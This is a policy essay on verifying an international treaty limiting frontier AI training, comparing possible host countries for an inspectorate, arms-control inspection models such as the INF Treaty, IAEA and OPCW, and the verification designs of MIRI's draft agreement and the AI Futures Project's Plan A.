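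In September 2026 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have made their country's neutrality stricter. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026) explains that the amendment would have barred sanctions on countries at war, except for UN sanctions and measures against evasion. Since the United States and China can both veto UN sanctions, the amendment would have come close to a promise never to sanction either of them in a war. Moscow urged voters to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026) reports that about 70% of voters and every canton rejected it, and that the foreign minister said Switzerland would go on deciding about sanctions case by case.

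China could reasonably ask what Switzerland would do in a war over Taiwan. Even a small yearly risk that a host becomes unacceptable to one of the powers adds up over the life of a treaty. If that risk were 3% a year, the host would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 54% chance of lasting twenty. The 3% is invented, but periods this long are realistic. The OPCW has been in The Hague for almost thirty years, so negotiators should judge hosts over a similar period.

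### What an AI host would need

These cases suggest four tests for a country that wants to host an AI inspectorate:

- **Acceptability:** Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to it, and expect to go on agreeing after a crisis.
- **Technical capability:** It would need engineers who understand large clusters of chips, and a laboratory where they could test monitoring equipment.
- **Resistance to espionage:** It would have to catch foreign spies and keep its own service out of the building.
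- **Independence in chips and finance:** Neither power should be able to cut off the inspectorate's hardware or money.

A country must pass the first test, because either power can refuse a host. Money can help with the second and third. The fourth is the hardest, since the United States controls the sale of most advanced AI chips and banks everywhere need access to dollars. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which also sits in The Hague. American companies could no longer freely do business with them, and a Dutch promise of immunity could not change that. An inspectorate could reduce the danger by buying its chips in advance and keeping a year or two of its budget in several currencies.

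### Who has offered what

Governments have been more willing to host AI meetings than to host an inspectorate. Some proposals for host countries come from people who do not speak for a government.

| Country | What its government has offered or asked for | What others have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | To host the 2027 AI summit and to fund Geneva's ambitions in AI | Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, expects existing international bodies in Geneva to apply their rules to AI |
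| Singapore | New international institutions for AI, without offering a seat | An opinion article proposes it as a convenor and testbed |
| Qatar | To host the International Labour Organization, a UN agency | Swiss officials see it as Geneva's strongest challenger in the Gulf |
| United Arab Emirates | To host the 2028 AI summit | Swiss officials list it among the countries trying to attract UN agencies |
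| Finland and Norway | A new institution for frontier AI, without naming a seat | – |

None of these is a bid to house an AI inspectorate. Governments may be waiting until there is something to bid for, as the Dutch waited to bid until the chemical weapons treaty was nearly finished.

### Switzerland

Switzerland has the best record as a meeting place. The United States and China both sent delegations to Geneva for their 2024 AI talks and their 2025 trade talks, so neither objects to the city for a conference. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called Geneva "the natural home" for work on AI governance, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). But Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported that he also wanted international governance of AI to be "minimal". An inspectorate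 with access to data centres would be hard to call minimal. Switzerland did not sign the Finland-Norway call at its launch.

The Swiss government has a strong reason to want new institutions. International organisations have cut or moved more than 3,000 jobs in Geneva since 2025, according to Reuters' *Once the city of peace, Geneva sees the United Nations' presence fade*. Swissinfo's *Rival cities vie to 'poach' international organisations from Geneva* (2026) reports that about 20 countries are trying to attract organisations away from Geneva, and that the Swiss government responded with a package of 269 million francs, part of which supports the city's work on AI. Swiss officials told Swissinfo that China had stepped up its engagement with Geneva's institutions as the United States withdrew. That would make Geneva easier for China to accept as a host, but it could make the United States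 more suspicious of the city.

Switzerland has more technical capability than its small AI industry suggests. Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva* says that Apertus, the country's open language model, does not compete with the leading American and Chinese ones. But an inspectorate needs people who know how training works and machines on which to repeat some of it, not the ability to build a leading model. The Swiss national supercomputer, which trained Apertus, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The chips are American, so Switzerland would depend on Washington for the next generation.

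### Singapore

Singapore's government has asked for new institutions without offering to house one. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN on 26 September 2026 that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, and he named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible template for an AI institution. He also said it was "too late to call for a halt" (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Singapore had signed the Finland-Norway call that week. Another minister, Tan Kiat How, wanted countries to agree on ways to evaluate models and report incidents (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Given these positions, Singapore could support a good deal of verification work, but its leaders have not endorsed a cap on training.

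A September 2026 opinion article in The Business Times, *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, proposes a larger role for Singapore. It argues that pacing AI worldwide would require verification methods that all sides trust, and that Singapore could serve as a convenor and a testbed for them. A testbed is much easier to agree on than a headquarters, because American and Chinese engineers could try to break the same monitoring device in a Singapore laboratory before their governments had signed anything, and either side could withdraw without ending a treaty.

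U.S. and Chinese AI companies already work in Singapore. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there and that Tencent has expanded its presence. This gives the city plenty of engineers and a practical interest in good relations with both powers, but it also gives foreign intelligence services plenty of cover. Singapore has acted against foreign influence before. In 2017 it expelled an academic it accused of working for a foreign government, which it did not name.

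Ang also describes a case showing that a company can move to Singapore and still be subject to Beijing's control. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters there in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale because Manus still had operations in China. A treaty body would have better protection, since China would have agreed to its immunity. But China could still put pressure on the body's Chinese employees through their families and careers at home, and Washington could put similar pressure on American employees.

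Singapore has also tried to avoid choosing between the two powers' AI alliances. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI, and in September it was considering an invitation to join WAICO, a China-led AI organisation in Shanghai. It may not be able to belong to both groups. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington was preparing to warn a dozen countries that joining WAICO would exclude them from Pax Silica.

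Singapore's neutrality is limited in other ways too. It lets the US Navy use its bases, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. Anyone who rules out Switzerland for sanctioning Russia would have to explain why Singapore should be treated differently.

The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad is a more immediate problem. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to a small laboratory belonging to an international body, but the US government can now decide which operators in Singapore get the best chips. China opposed the rule and threatened countermeasures, so it would have reason to object to a laboratory that needed American permission to replace its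 equipment.

On 1 December an American official, Jacob Helberg, said that the United States was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation with the rule, according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026). Helping to write a standard for trusted data centres would be useful experience for a verification testbed, but Beijing could see it as helping to enforce an American embargo.

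Candidates that are not on the list of countries could still face US limits on chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, including Switzerland, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, but a later president could introduce a similar one.

### The Gulf and the Nordic countries

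Qatar and the United Arab Emirates can pay for almost anything an inspectorate might need. Swiss officials described Qatar's approaches to organisations in Geneva as "very attractive financial offers", and TRT World's *Nations vie to host UN and its agencies amid funding crisis* (2025) reported Qatar's proposal to house the International Labour Organization. Both countries have experience as mediators, and neither joined the sanctions on Russia. The Emirates signed the Finland-Norway call and, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), will host the AI summit in 2028.

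Their investments create a conflict of interest, however. Qatar's state investment fund owns a stake in Anthropic, and an Emirati state-backed fund has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The host would profit if the inspectorate were lenient with those companies. The Emirates is also building very large data centres with American chips and partners. It would therefore host the inspectorate while being inspected itself, and it would depend on the US government for its own AI plans.

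Physical safety is another concern. In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas officials were discussing a ceasefire proposal, although Qatar was mediating the talks and is a close American partner. Neither power is likely to attack an AI inspectorate, but a regional war could easily close the airport when inspectors need to travel.

Finland and Norway have done more than most countries to promote an institution for frontier AI, and both have reliable courts and skilled engineers. But both belong to NATO. Norway has been a member since 1949, and Finland, which was neutral when Helsinki hosted American and Soviet arms negotiators, joined in 2023. China might accept either as a place for a meeting, but it would be much less likely to let a member of an American-led alliance control the building where inspectors kept records of Chinese data centres.

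### Dividing the work among several hosts

The two powers could split the host's functions between countries. For example, they could hold their meetings in Geneva, test equipment in Singapore and keep copies of the inspectorate's encrypted records in both. The OPCW already works partly in this way, sending samples to at least two outside laboratories in different countries.

A second host would provide some insurance. At the invented 3% yearly risk, each host would have a 26% chance of becoming unacceptable within ten years, and the chance of losing both would be about 7% if the risks were independent. They would not be fully independent, because a war over Taiwan could force Switzerland and Singapore to take sides at the same time. Each extra site also gives spies another place to attack. The Russian officers whom the Dutch caught in 2018 had train tickets to Switzerland, and Dutch intelligence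 said they planned to visit a laboratory there that worked for the OPCW.

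## Inspection by rivals, by an existing agency or by a new one

Besides choosing a host country for the offices, the treaty's members have to decide who will inspect the data centres. Arms control treaties have used three models. In party-on-party inspection, members send their own officials to inspect one another. In delegated inspection, they give the work to an existing international body. In the third model, a treaty-created inspectorate, the agreement sets up a new body to do it. The table shows how each model works under one major treaty.

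| | Party-on-party: INF Treaty (1987) | Delegated: Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Treaty-created: Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inspectors | Each government, from its own citizens | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the inspected state's consent | The OPCW, which sends its list to all members |
| Who receives the data | Both governments | The IAEA, which gives details only to its board and to staff who need them | The OPCW, which tells its members' Executive Council of any doubts |
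| Who pays | The inspecting government for resident teams, the inspected one for the upkeep of short visits | IAEA members through its budget, while states cover their own costs | OPCW members, with owners of chemical weapons paying for checks on them |
| What the inspected state may refuse | Individual resident inspectors, and entry to the monitored plant | Individual inspectors, and letting sensitive designs leave the site | Individual inspectors, if it objects in advance, and a view of unrelated secrets |

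### Rivals at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It allowed each to keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988 the first 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Ural Mountains, and 22 Soviet inspectors arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams could watch the gates and patrol the fence but not enter the plant, as *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains.

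Votkinsk was a hard case because it still assembled a legal missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20. Their first stages were alike, and both missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had an extra stage, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, against 2.87 metres for the SS-20. Checking shipments took several steps:

1. Before a shipment reached the gate, Soviet officials declared whether it contained a missile or stage as large and heavy as the banned type.
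2. The Americans measured and weighed the railcar. If it was too small or too light to hold such a missile, it could leave.
3. If it did hold a large missile, they measured the canister and could scan it to find the length of the stages inside.
4. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look at the missile without removing it.
5. At the end of each month, the team leader reported on the traffic. Soviet officials could add comments, and each government kept a copy.

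The eight openings would not have been enough by themselves. Suppose 100 canisters left the plant in a year and the Americans opened eight at random. They would have had an 8% chance of finding an SS-20 if one was hidden, and a 58% chance of finding at least one if ten were. The scanner made it much harder to hide even one missile.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah had less to look for than the Americans at Votkinsk. The Utah plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States offered it for inspection to match the access the Soviets gave at Votkinsk. But the Soviet inspectors' presence gave the Americans some protection. According to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, equal treatment of inspectors at the two plants was a significant issue in the first weeks. Either government could answer obstruction by obstructing the other's team, which an international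 agency cannot do.

### An existing agency: the IAEA

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China. Every other member must accept inspections by the IAEA, which was founded 11 years before the treaty opened for signature. Under the standard agreement, a state counts its own nuclear material and reports the totals. Inspectors then make independent measurements and take samples. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. The agency then calculates how much is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. If it cannot confirm that the state has not diverted any material, its board can report the matter to the UN Security Council.

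The IAEA runs a large inspection system. It made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

A state can turn down individual IAEA inspectors, though the agency's board may act if repeated refusals hold up inspections. It can also withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that it has not promised to avoid, such as fuel for submarines. It must tell the IAEA roughly how much it has withdrawn, but it need not reveal classified details of the use. A similar clause in an AI treaty would be a serious loophole, because a government could remove a large cluster from inspection by declaring its work military and then use it for a frontier training run.

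The agency's record is also weak evidence of how the United States and China would behave, because both are nuclear-weapon states and accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily, at facilities they choose to offer.

### A new body: the chemical weapons inspectorate

The United States and China both accept compulsory inspections from the OPCW, including at commercial chemical plants. These inspections are the most relevant precedent for sending international inspectors into private companies in both countries.

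The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took a long time to build. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and a preparatory commission spent four years writing procedures, choosing equipment and training inspectors. Inspections began soon after the convention took effect in April 1997. The INF Treaty's resident inspectors, by contrast, started work less than seven months after the treaty was signed. This was partly because the INF Treaty needed only two ratifications, while the convention needed 65. The United States and the Soviet Union could also use their own soldiers, linguists and engineers, while the OPCW had to recruit staff.

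Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. A member has 30 days to object to anyone on the inspectors' list, but it cannot remove an accepted inspector from a team that is already on its way. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed. They could not guarantee that the declarations were complete, and Syria's declaration was incomplete.

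During the Chemical Weapons Convention's most intrusive inspections, a state may protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. These measures leave most of the evidence at a chemical plant in place, because it is in the pipes and tanks. At a data centre, the evidence is in the computers, so the same rule in an AI treaty would let the inspected state log off the machines that inspectors need to examine.

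### What 99 verification mechanisms show

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 researchers and practitioners to search the database for lessons about AI. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms, or individual provisions for checking compliance, in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

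International institutions carried out 47.4% of the mechanisms in treaties with more than two members, but only 4.9% of those in treaties between two states, where the parties' own inspectors did the rest. Even in the multilateral treaties, states inspected each other slightly more often than they used an institution. The breakdown published by Uppsala University implies that they did so in 20 of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, while ten used a body that the treaty created and eight used an existing one.

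Andersson Sundén and colleagues give two reasons why larger treaties rely on institutions. One is that mutual inspection is hard to coordinate, since 20 states all inspecting one another would have 380 separate inspecting relationships to organise. The other is that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. Uppsala University found that institutional inspectors tend to get access to whole areas, while rivals' inspectors tend to get a closer look at particular items, as the Americans did with the missile canisters.

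The database also covers national technical means, the satellites and similar systems that each side uses to monitor the other. It lists ten promises not to interfere with these systems and seven not to hide things from them, all in two-state treaties. But the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed, bans both interference and concealment. A multilateral AI treaty with such a promise would therefore not be entirely new, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that it would be.

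These promises would be valuable in an AI agreement whichever inspectors the parties chose. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to look for secret data centres without entering a country, including heat images, power consumption, customs records and large payments. A cheater could respond by building the data centre underground or inside a power station. A ban on concealment would make hiding it this way a violation, even if nobody could prove what the chips were doing.

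Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras that transmit pictures, at eight to nine times the rate of national ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for monitoring computing power continuously, with visits as a backup. But the difference may only reflect how many sites each inspector has to cover. An agency with more than a thousand sites cannot station people at all of them, whereas the Americans had only one plant to watch at Votkinsk and could live there. An AI treaty covering a few dozen very large data centres would fall between these two cases.

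### Why the numbers do not show what states will accept

The database contains only treaties that governments concluded, so it cannot show whether two rivals are most likely to agree if they inspect each other. Suppose negotiators proposed rival inspectors in 95 sets of talks and 19 succeeded, while they proposed an outside agency in two and one succeeded. Rival inspectors would then appear in 95% of the resulting treaties, even though only 20% of the talks proposing them succeeded, compared with 50% for the agency. To learn which model helps governments reach agreement, researchers would need to study the failed talks as well.

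Many of the 61 two-state mechanisms come from a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow, whose negotiators reused what had worked before, so they are not independent decisions either. The figures therefore reflect that one relationship more than a general rule about rivals.

In a third study from the same event, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) attribute those treaties' thorough verification to "political symmetry", meaning that both superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, scored 18.82.

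The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and the explanation does not fit every case. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ranked fourth, with a score of 48.82, even though it was asymmetrical. The IAEA inspected Iran, and nobody inspected the other parties in return. An existing agency can therefore be almost as intrusive as a rival, at least when powerful states are pressing a weaker state. If symmetry does matter, the large American lead in computing power is an obstacle to intrusive inspection of AI.

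Governments also often make agreements without verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so no treaty now sends American and Russian inspectors to each other's nuclear bases. The officials who know how to run such inspections will gradually retire.

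The teams at the event disagreed on what to recommend. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation for AI, while Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* proposes starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee their own AI laboratories.

### The Soviet objection to Euratom

We can learn more about what states will accept from failed proposals, and the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty produced several. Six West European countries, including West Germany, Italy and France, already had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and wanted it to keep inspecting them. The Soviet Union regarded this as self-inspection by American allies and was especially worried about West Germany. *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), an American intelligence note, reported that Moscow insisted on an article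 that named only the IAEA.

West Germany and Italy objected to the IAEA in turn, because some of its inspectors could be Soviet citizens. American officials were caught between their allies and Moscow. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not doubt Euratom's honesty but feared that other regions would form their own small "families" of nations and inspect themselves.

George Bunn, an American negotiator, described the compromise in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). An official in Washington suggested that Euratom do the basic inspections, like a company's bookkeeper, and that the IAEA check its work, like an outside accountant. A Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, then proposed letting countries make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". That wording could give Euratom a role without naming it in the treaty. Neither delegation had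 permission to make such an offer, so each told its capital that the draft had come from the other.

The two superpowers presented an agreed text in January 1968, but Euratom's members delayed ratification to keep their bargaining power while the IAEA worked out the detailed rules. Their joint agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1977. The compromise settled who would inspect, but led to a long negotiation over how much each inspector would do.

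If American and British institutes inspected each other's laboratories and asked Beijing to trust the result, China could object, as the Soviet Union did to Euratom, that this was self-inspection. National institutes might still do the daily work, but an outside verifier that saw only their reports would add little. The Euratom arrangement was more than self-inspection because the IAEA had the right to take its own measurements, and an AI verifier would need a similar right.

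### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil built a two-layer system by starting with mutual inspection and then adding the IAEA. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither wanted the IAEA to inspect its whole nuclear programme. In November 1990 they created a common system of nuclear accounting, began inspecting each other and opened talks with the IAEA, according to a chronology by Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC. That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement based on the common system.

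ABACC combines features of all three models. Brazil and Argentina each nominate inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. Inspectors from each country inspect sites in the other. The secretariat has six staff from each country, and its two top officials swap posts every year. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 112 inspections that year, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 separate visits to check the design of facilities. ABACC made 119 inspections in 2025. It carries out joint inspections with the IAEA, and the two agencies share surveillance systems.

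The neighbours accepted each other's inspectors before they accepted the IAEA's, and the IAEA then gave other countries a reason to believe the results. Without that outside check, two friendly governments might have overlooked each other's violations.

A 2025 United Nations document praises Argentina and Brazil's reciprocal inspections as having no parallel in the world, which also means that no other pair of countries has copied the model in more than 30 years. The two countries had favourable conditions. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both, relations were improving, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect. The United States and China would start with far more suspicion and more valuable secrets.

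### What carries over to data centres

Wasil and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to chip factories, data centres and the offices of AI developers. The factories are most like the missile plant at Votkinsk, since inspectors at the gate could count finished chips without learning how they are made. But chips are so much smaller than missiles that ten thousand would fit in a van, so inspectors would have to open boxes instead of measuring vehicles.

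Gate inspections are less useful at a data centre. Inspectors could count the chips going in, but a trained model can be sent out over a network. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run. At developers' offices, inspectors would interview staff, read documents and perhaps review code. A rival's officials would learn the most there, so governments would have the strongest reason to want someone else to inspect those offices.

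Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three weaknesses in the comparison with arms control. The first is dual use, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian purpose. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing for a substance. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the OPCW also monitors chemicals such as phosgene, which is a poison gas but is also used to make plastics. A compute threshold also avoids much of the problem because it limits the size of a training run whatever its purpose, but inspectors would still need to distinguish one huge run from thousands of ordinary customers' jobs.

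Pay is another difficulty. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Matching those salaries would be affordable, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 1.4% of what the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost in 2025. Persuading governments to pay international civil servants so much would be harder. Not every inspector needs to be a leading researcher, though, since technicians could count chips and check seals.

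The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. ABACC's inspectors instead keep their jobs in the nuclear industry and join missions when the agency calls them. In 2024, 55 of them inspected for an average of about ten days each. An AI inspectorate could borrow engineers in the same way, but they would return to companies that compete with the ones they had inspected. That would be a much bigger problem in AI than it is between two small nuclear industries, and long bans on working for competitors would discourage good people from applying.

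The last weakness is that rules change slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Yet even the OPCW had to update its list of banned chemicals after the attack on Sergei Skripal in March 2018, when its members added the Novichok family of nerve agents. They used a simplified procedure that required no new ratifications, but the change still took until June 2020. A 27-month delay would be longer than a whole cycle of AI development.

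Two governments can change inspection rules faster than a larger group can. The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union agree on improvements to the inspection procedures without formally amending the treaty. A US-China agreement could allow the same for technical details, such as how to count a new type of chip. If other countries joined later, the two governments would have to decide whether to share the power to make these changes.

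## How the main proposals for AI treaties assign verification

No government has published a draft treaty limiting frontier training, but researchers have written several. In nearly all these drafts, verification would start with a count of chips. They differ over who would inspect data centres, who would see the results and who could declare that a member had broken the treaty.

### MIRI's coalition led by the United States and China

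The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It sets out the articles of a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet and suggest starting with smaller transparency measures.

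Any country could join the coalition, but its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would do the daily work under a director-general whom the council would appoint and could recall. Each council member could veto the CTB's decisions.

| What the draft limits | Level | Rule above that level |
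|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Chips in one place or network | The equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 in 2025 | Move to a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are very low. The 100,000-chip cluster that would need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP would reach 10^24 in about seven hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about three times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous. They also cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of what it was. At that rate, a developer three years from now could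 match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The draft bans research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient. It also lets the director-general change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The limit on chips follows from the limits on training, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

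Each government would have 120 days to find the chip clusters on its territory, gather them into declared facilities and send the CTB a register of the chips' locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep running existing models, but they would have to switch off any group of chips if the CTB could no longer tell what it was doing.

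The draft also covers military sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Including these sites is stricter than the IAEA's exemption for submarine fuel.

American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at every training run above 10^22 FLOP, in any country, and either could refuse permission. The CTB would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments unfiltered, and each would also run its own verification with its intelligence agencies. This makes the CTB weaker than the IAEA, because it would organise the work but leave the two powers to draw their own conclusions.

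The rest of the treaty in the MIRI paper could work with different inspectors. The paper puts American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk research organisations, while Article IX of a closely matching draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses auditors from an international agency.

The draft is weakest when the suspected country is the United States or China. Any member could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection at home. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

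The council appears to use the same consensus rule to decide whether someone has broken the treaty. If it cannot agree, a member with credible evidence may still take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. In practice, the United States and China would each decide alone whether the other had broken the treaty. The council reviews protective actions, but the country that took them may have a seat on the council.

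### Plan A, in which rivals audit each other's companies

On 9 July 2026 another American nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan is written as a year-by-year story in which the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts.

Under Plan A, each government would continue to regulate its own companies. It would tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and nearly all AI chips would end up in licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Alexander (2026) says in *Introducing Plan A* that the deal should be safe to sign even if the other side tries as hard as it can to cheat. Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its listed authors.

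The chip count relies on companies more than MIRI's does. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, it goes through these steps:

1. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, worth about $100 million, publicly declare their large purchases. Chipmakers and other suppliers declare their sales.
2. Analysts in many countries compare the two lists, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites.
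3. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100s.
4. About 1% of sales still lead nowhere, mostly because smugglers kept no records or because owners retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal about half of these.
5. Both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who declares the rest.

Alexander says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto points out a slightly different figure in the main scenario, where each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

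Either figure leaves a cheater with many chips. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the world's computing power, the world total is equivalent to 280 million H100s, and 1% is 2.8 million. These would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a day if they ran as a single cluster at 40% utilisation. They would also draw about four gigawatts at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus used, so a cheater would have to spread them across many sites and accept slower training.

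According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation assumes that the project starts far behind and can't improve its methods quickly. Scher and colleagues prefer to use the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the world's total, because the danger depends on that number.

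The 98.5% figure also looks optimistic today. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggled chips in China alone make up about 3% of the world's computing power, twice the 1.5% the plan expects to miss. If Beijing wanted to find these chips, a treaty would make some of them easier to find, since Beijing could offer their owners an amnesty.

Plan A would let almost everyone see the results of verification. Companies would publish nearly all their AI research, though people's conversations with AI models would stay private. Rival companies and outside experts could then spot a dangerous practice that government auditors had missed. MIRI's draft would instead send the most sensitive findings to two governments.

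Neither arrangement is safe if researchers discover a way to make training far cheaper. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn the method, and each could use it without the other knowing. If companies published it, small groups anywhere could use it too.

In Plan A's scenario, countries ban a practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The plan gives no court or council the job of declaring a violation. The United States and China each deliberately build computing power where the other could destroy it if the deal broke down.

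### One alarm under both designs

Suppose a data centre in China is permitted only to run existing models, and its power use rises by 30 megawatts one night. That is enough to run another 20,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. The cause could be extra cooling in hot weather, more customer requests, or a forbidden training run. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours.

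Under MIRI's draft, the case could go through five stages:

1. The CTB compares the power readings with the operator's list of jobs and has someone rerun a sample.
2. If the numbers still don't match, Washington formally raises its concern. Beijing has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
3. Washington asks the council for a challenge inspection, which Beijing can block.
4. The council considers whether China has broken the treaty. Beijing can probably block that finding too.
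5. Washington decides whether to act alone.

Under the dispute procedure, the training run could be over before China had to acknowledge the question. The CTB's power to have the chips switched off is therefore more useful, but China could veto that decision too. The outcome depends on whether Chinese leaders would let a large data centre stand idle while the two sides argued.

Under Plan A, American auditors would check the monitoring devices at the site. If the devices worked and had recorded only ordinary use, the matter could end that morning. If they had recorded training, or had stopped working, the Chinese regulator would have to decide whether to shut down a Chinese company's computers. Outside experts could search published research for clues, but a company training in secret would be very unlikely to publish evidence of it.

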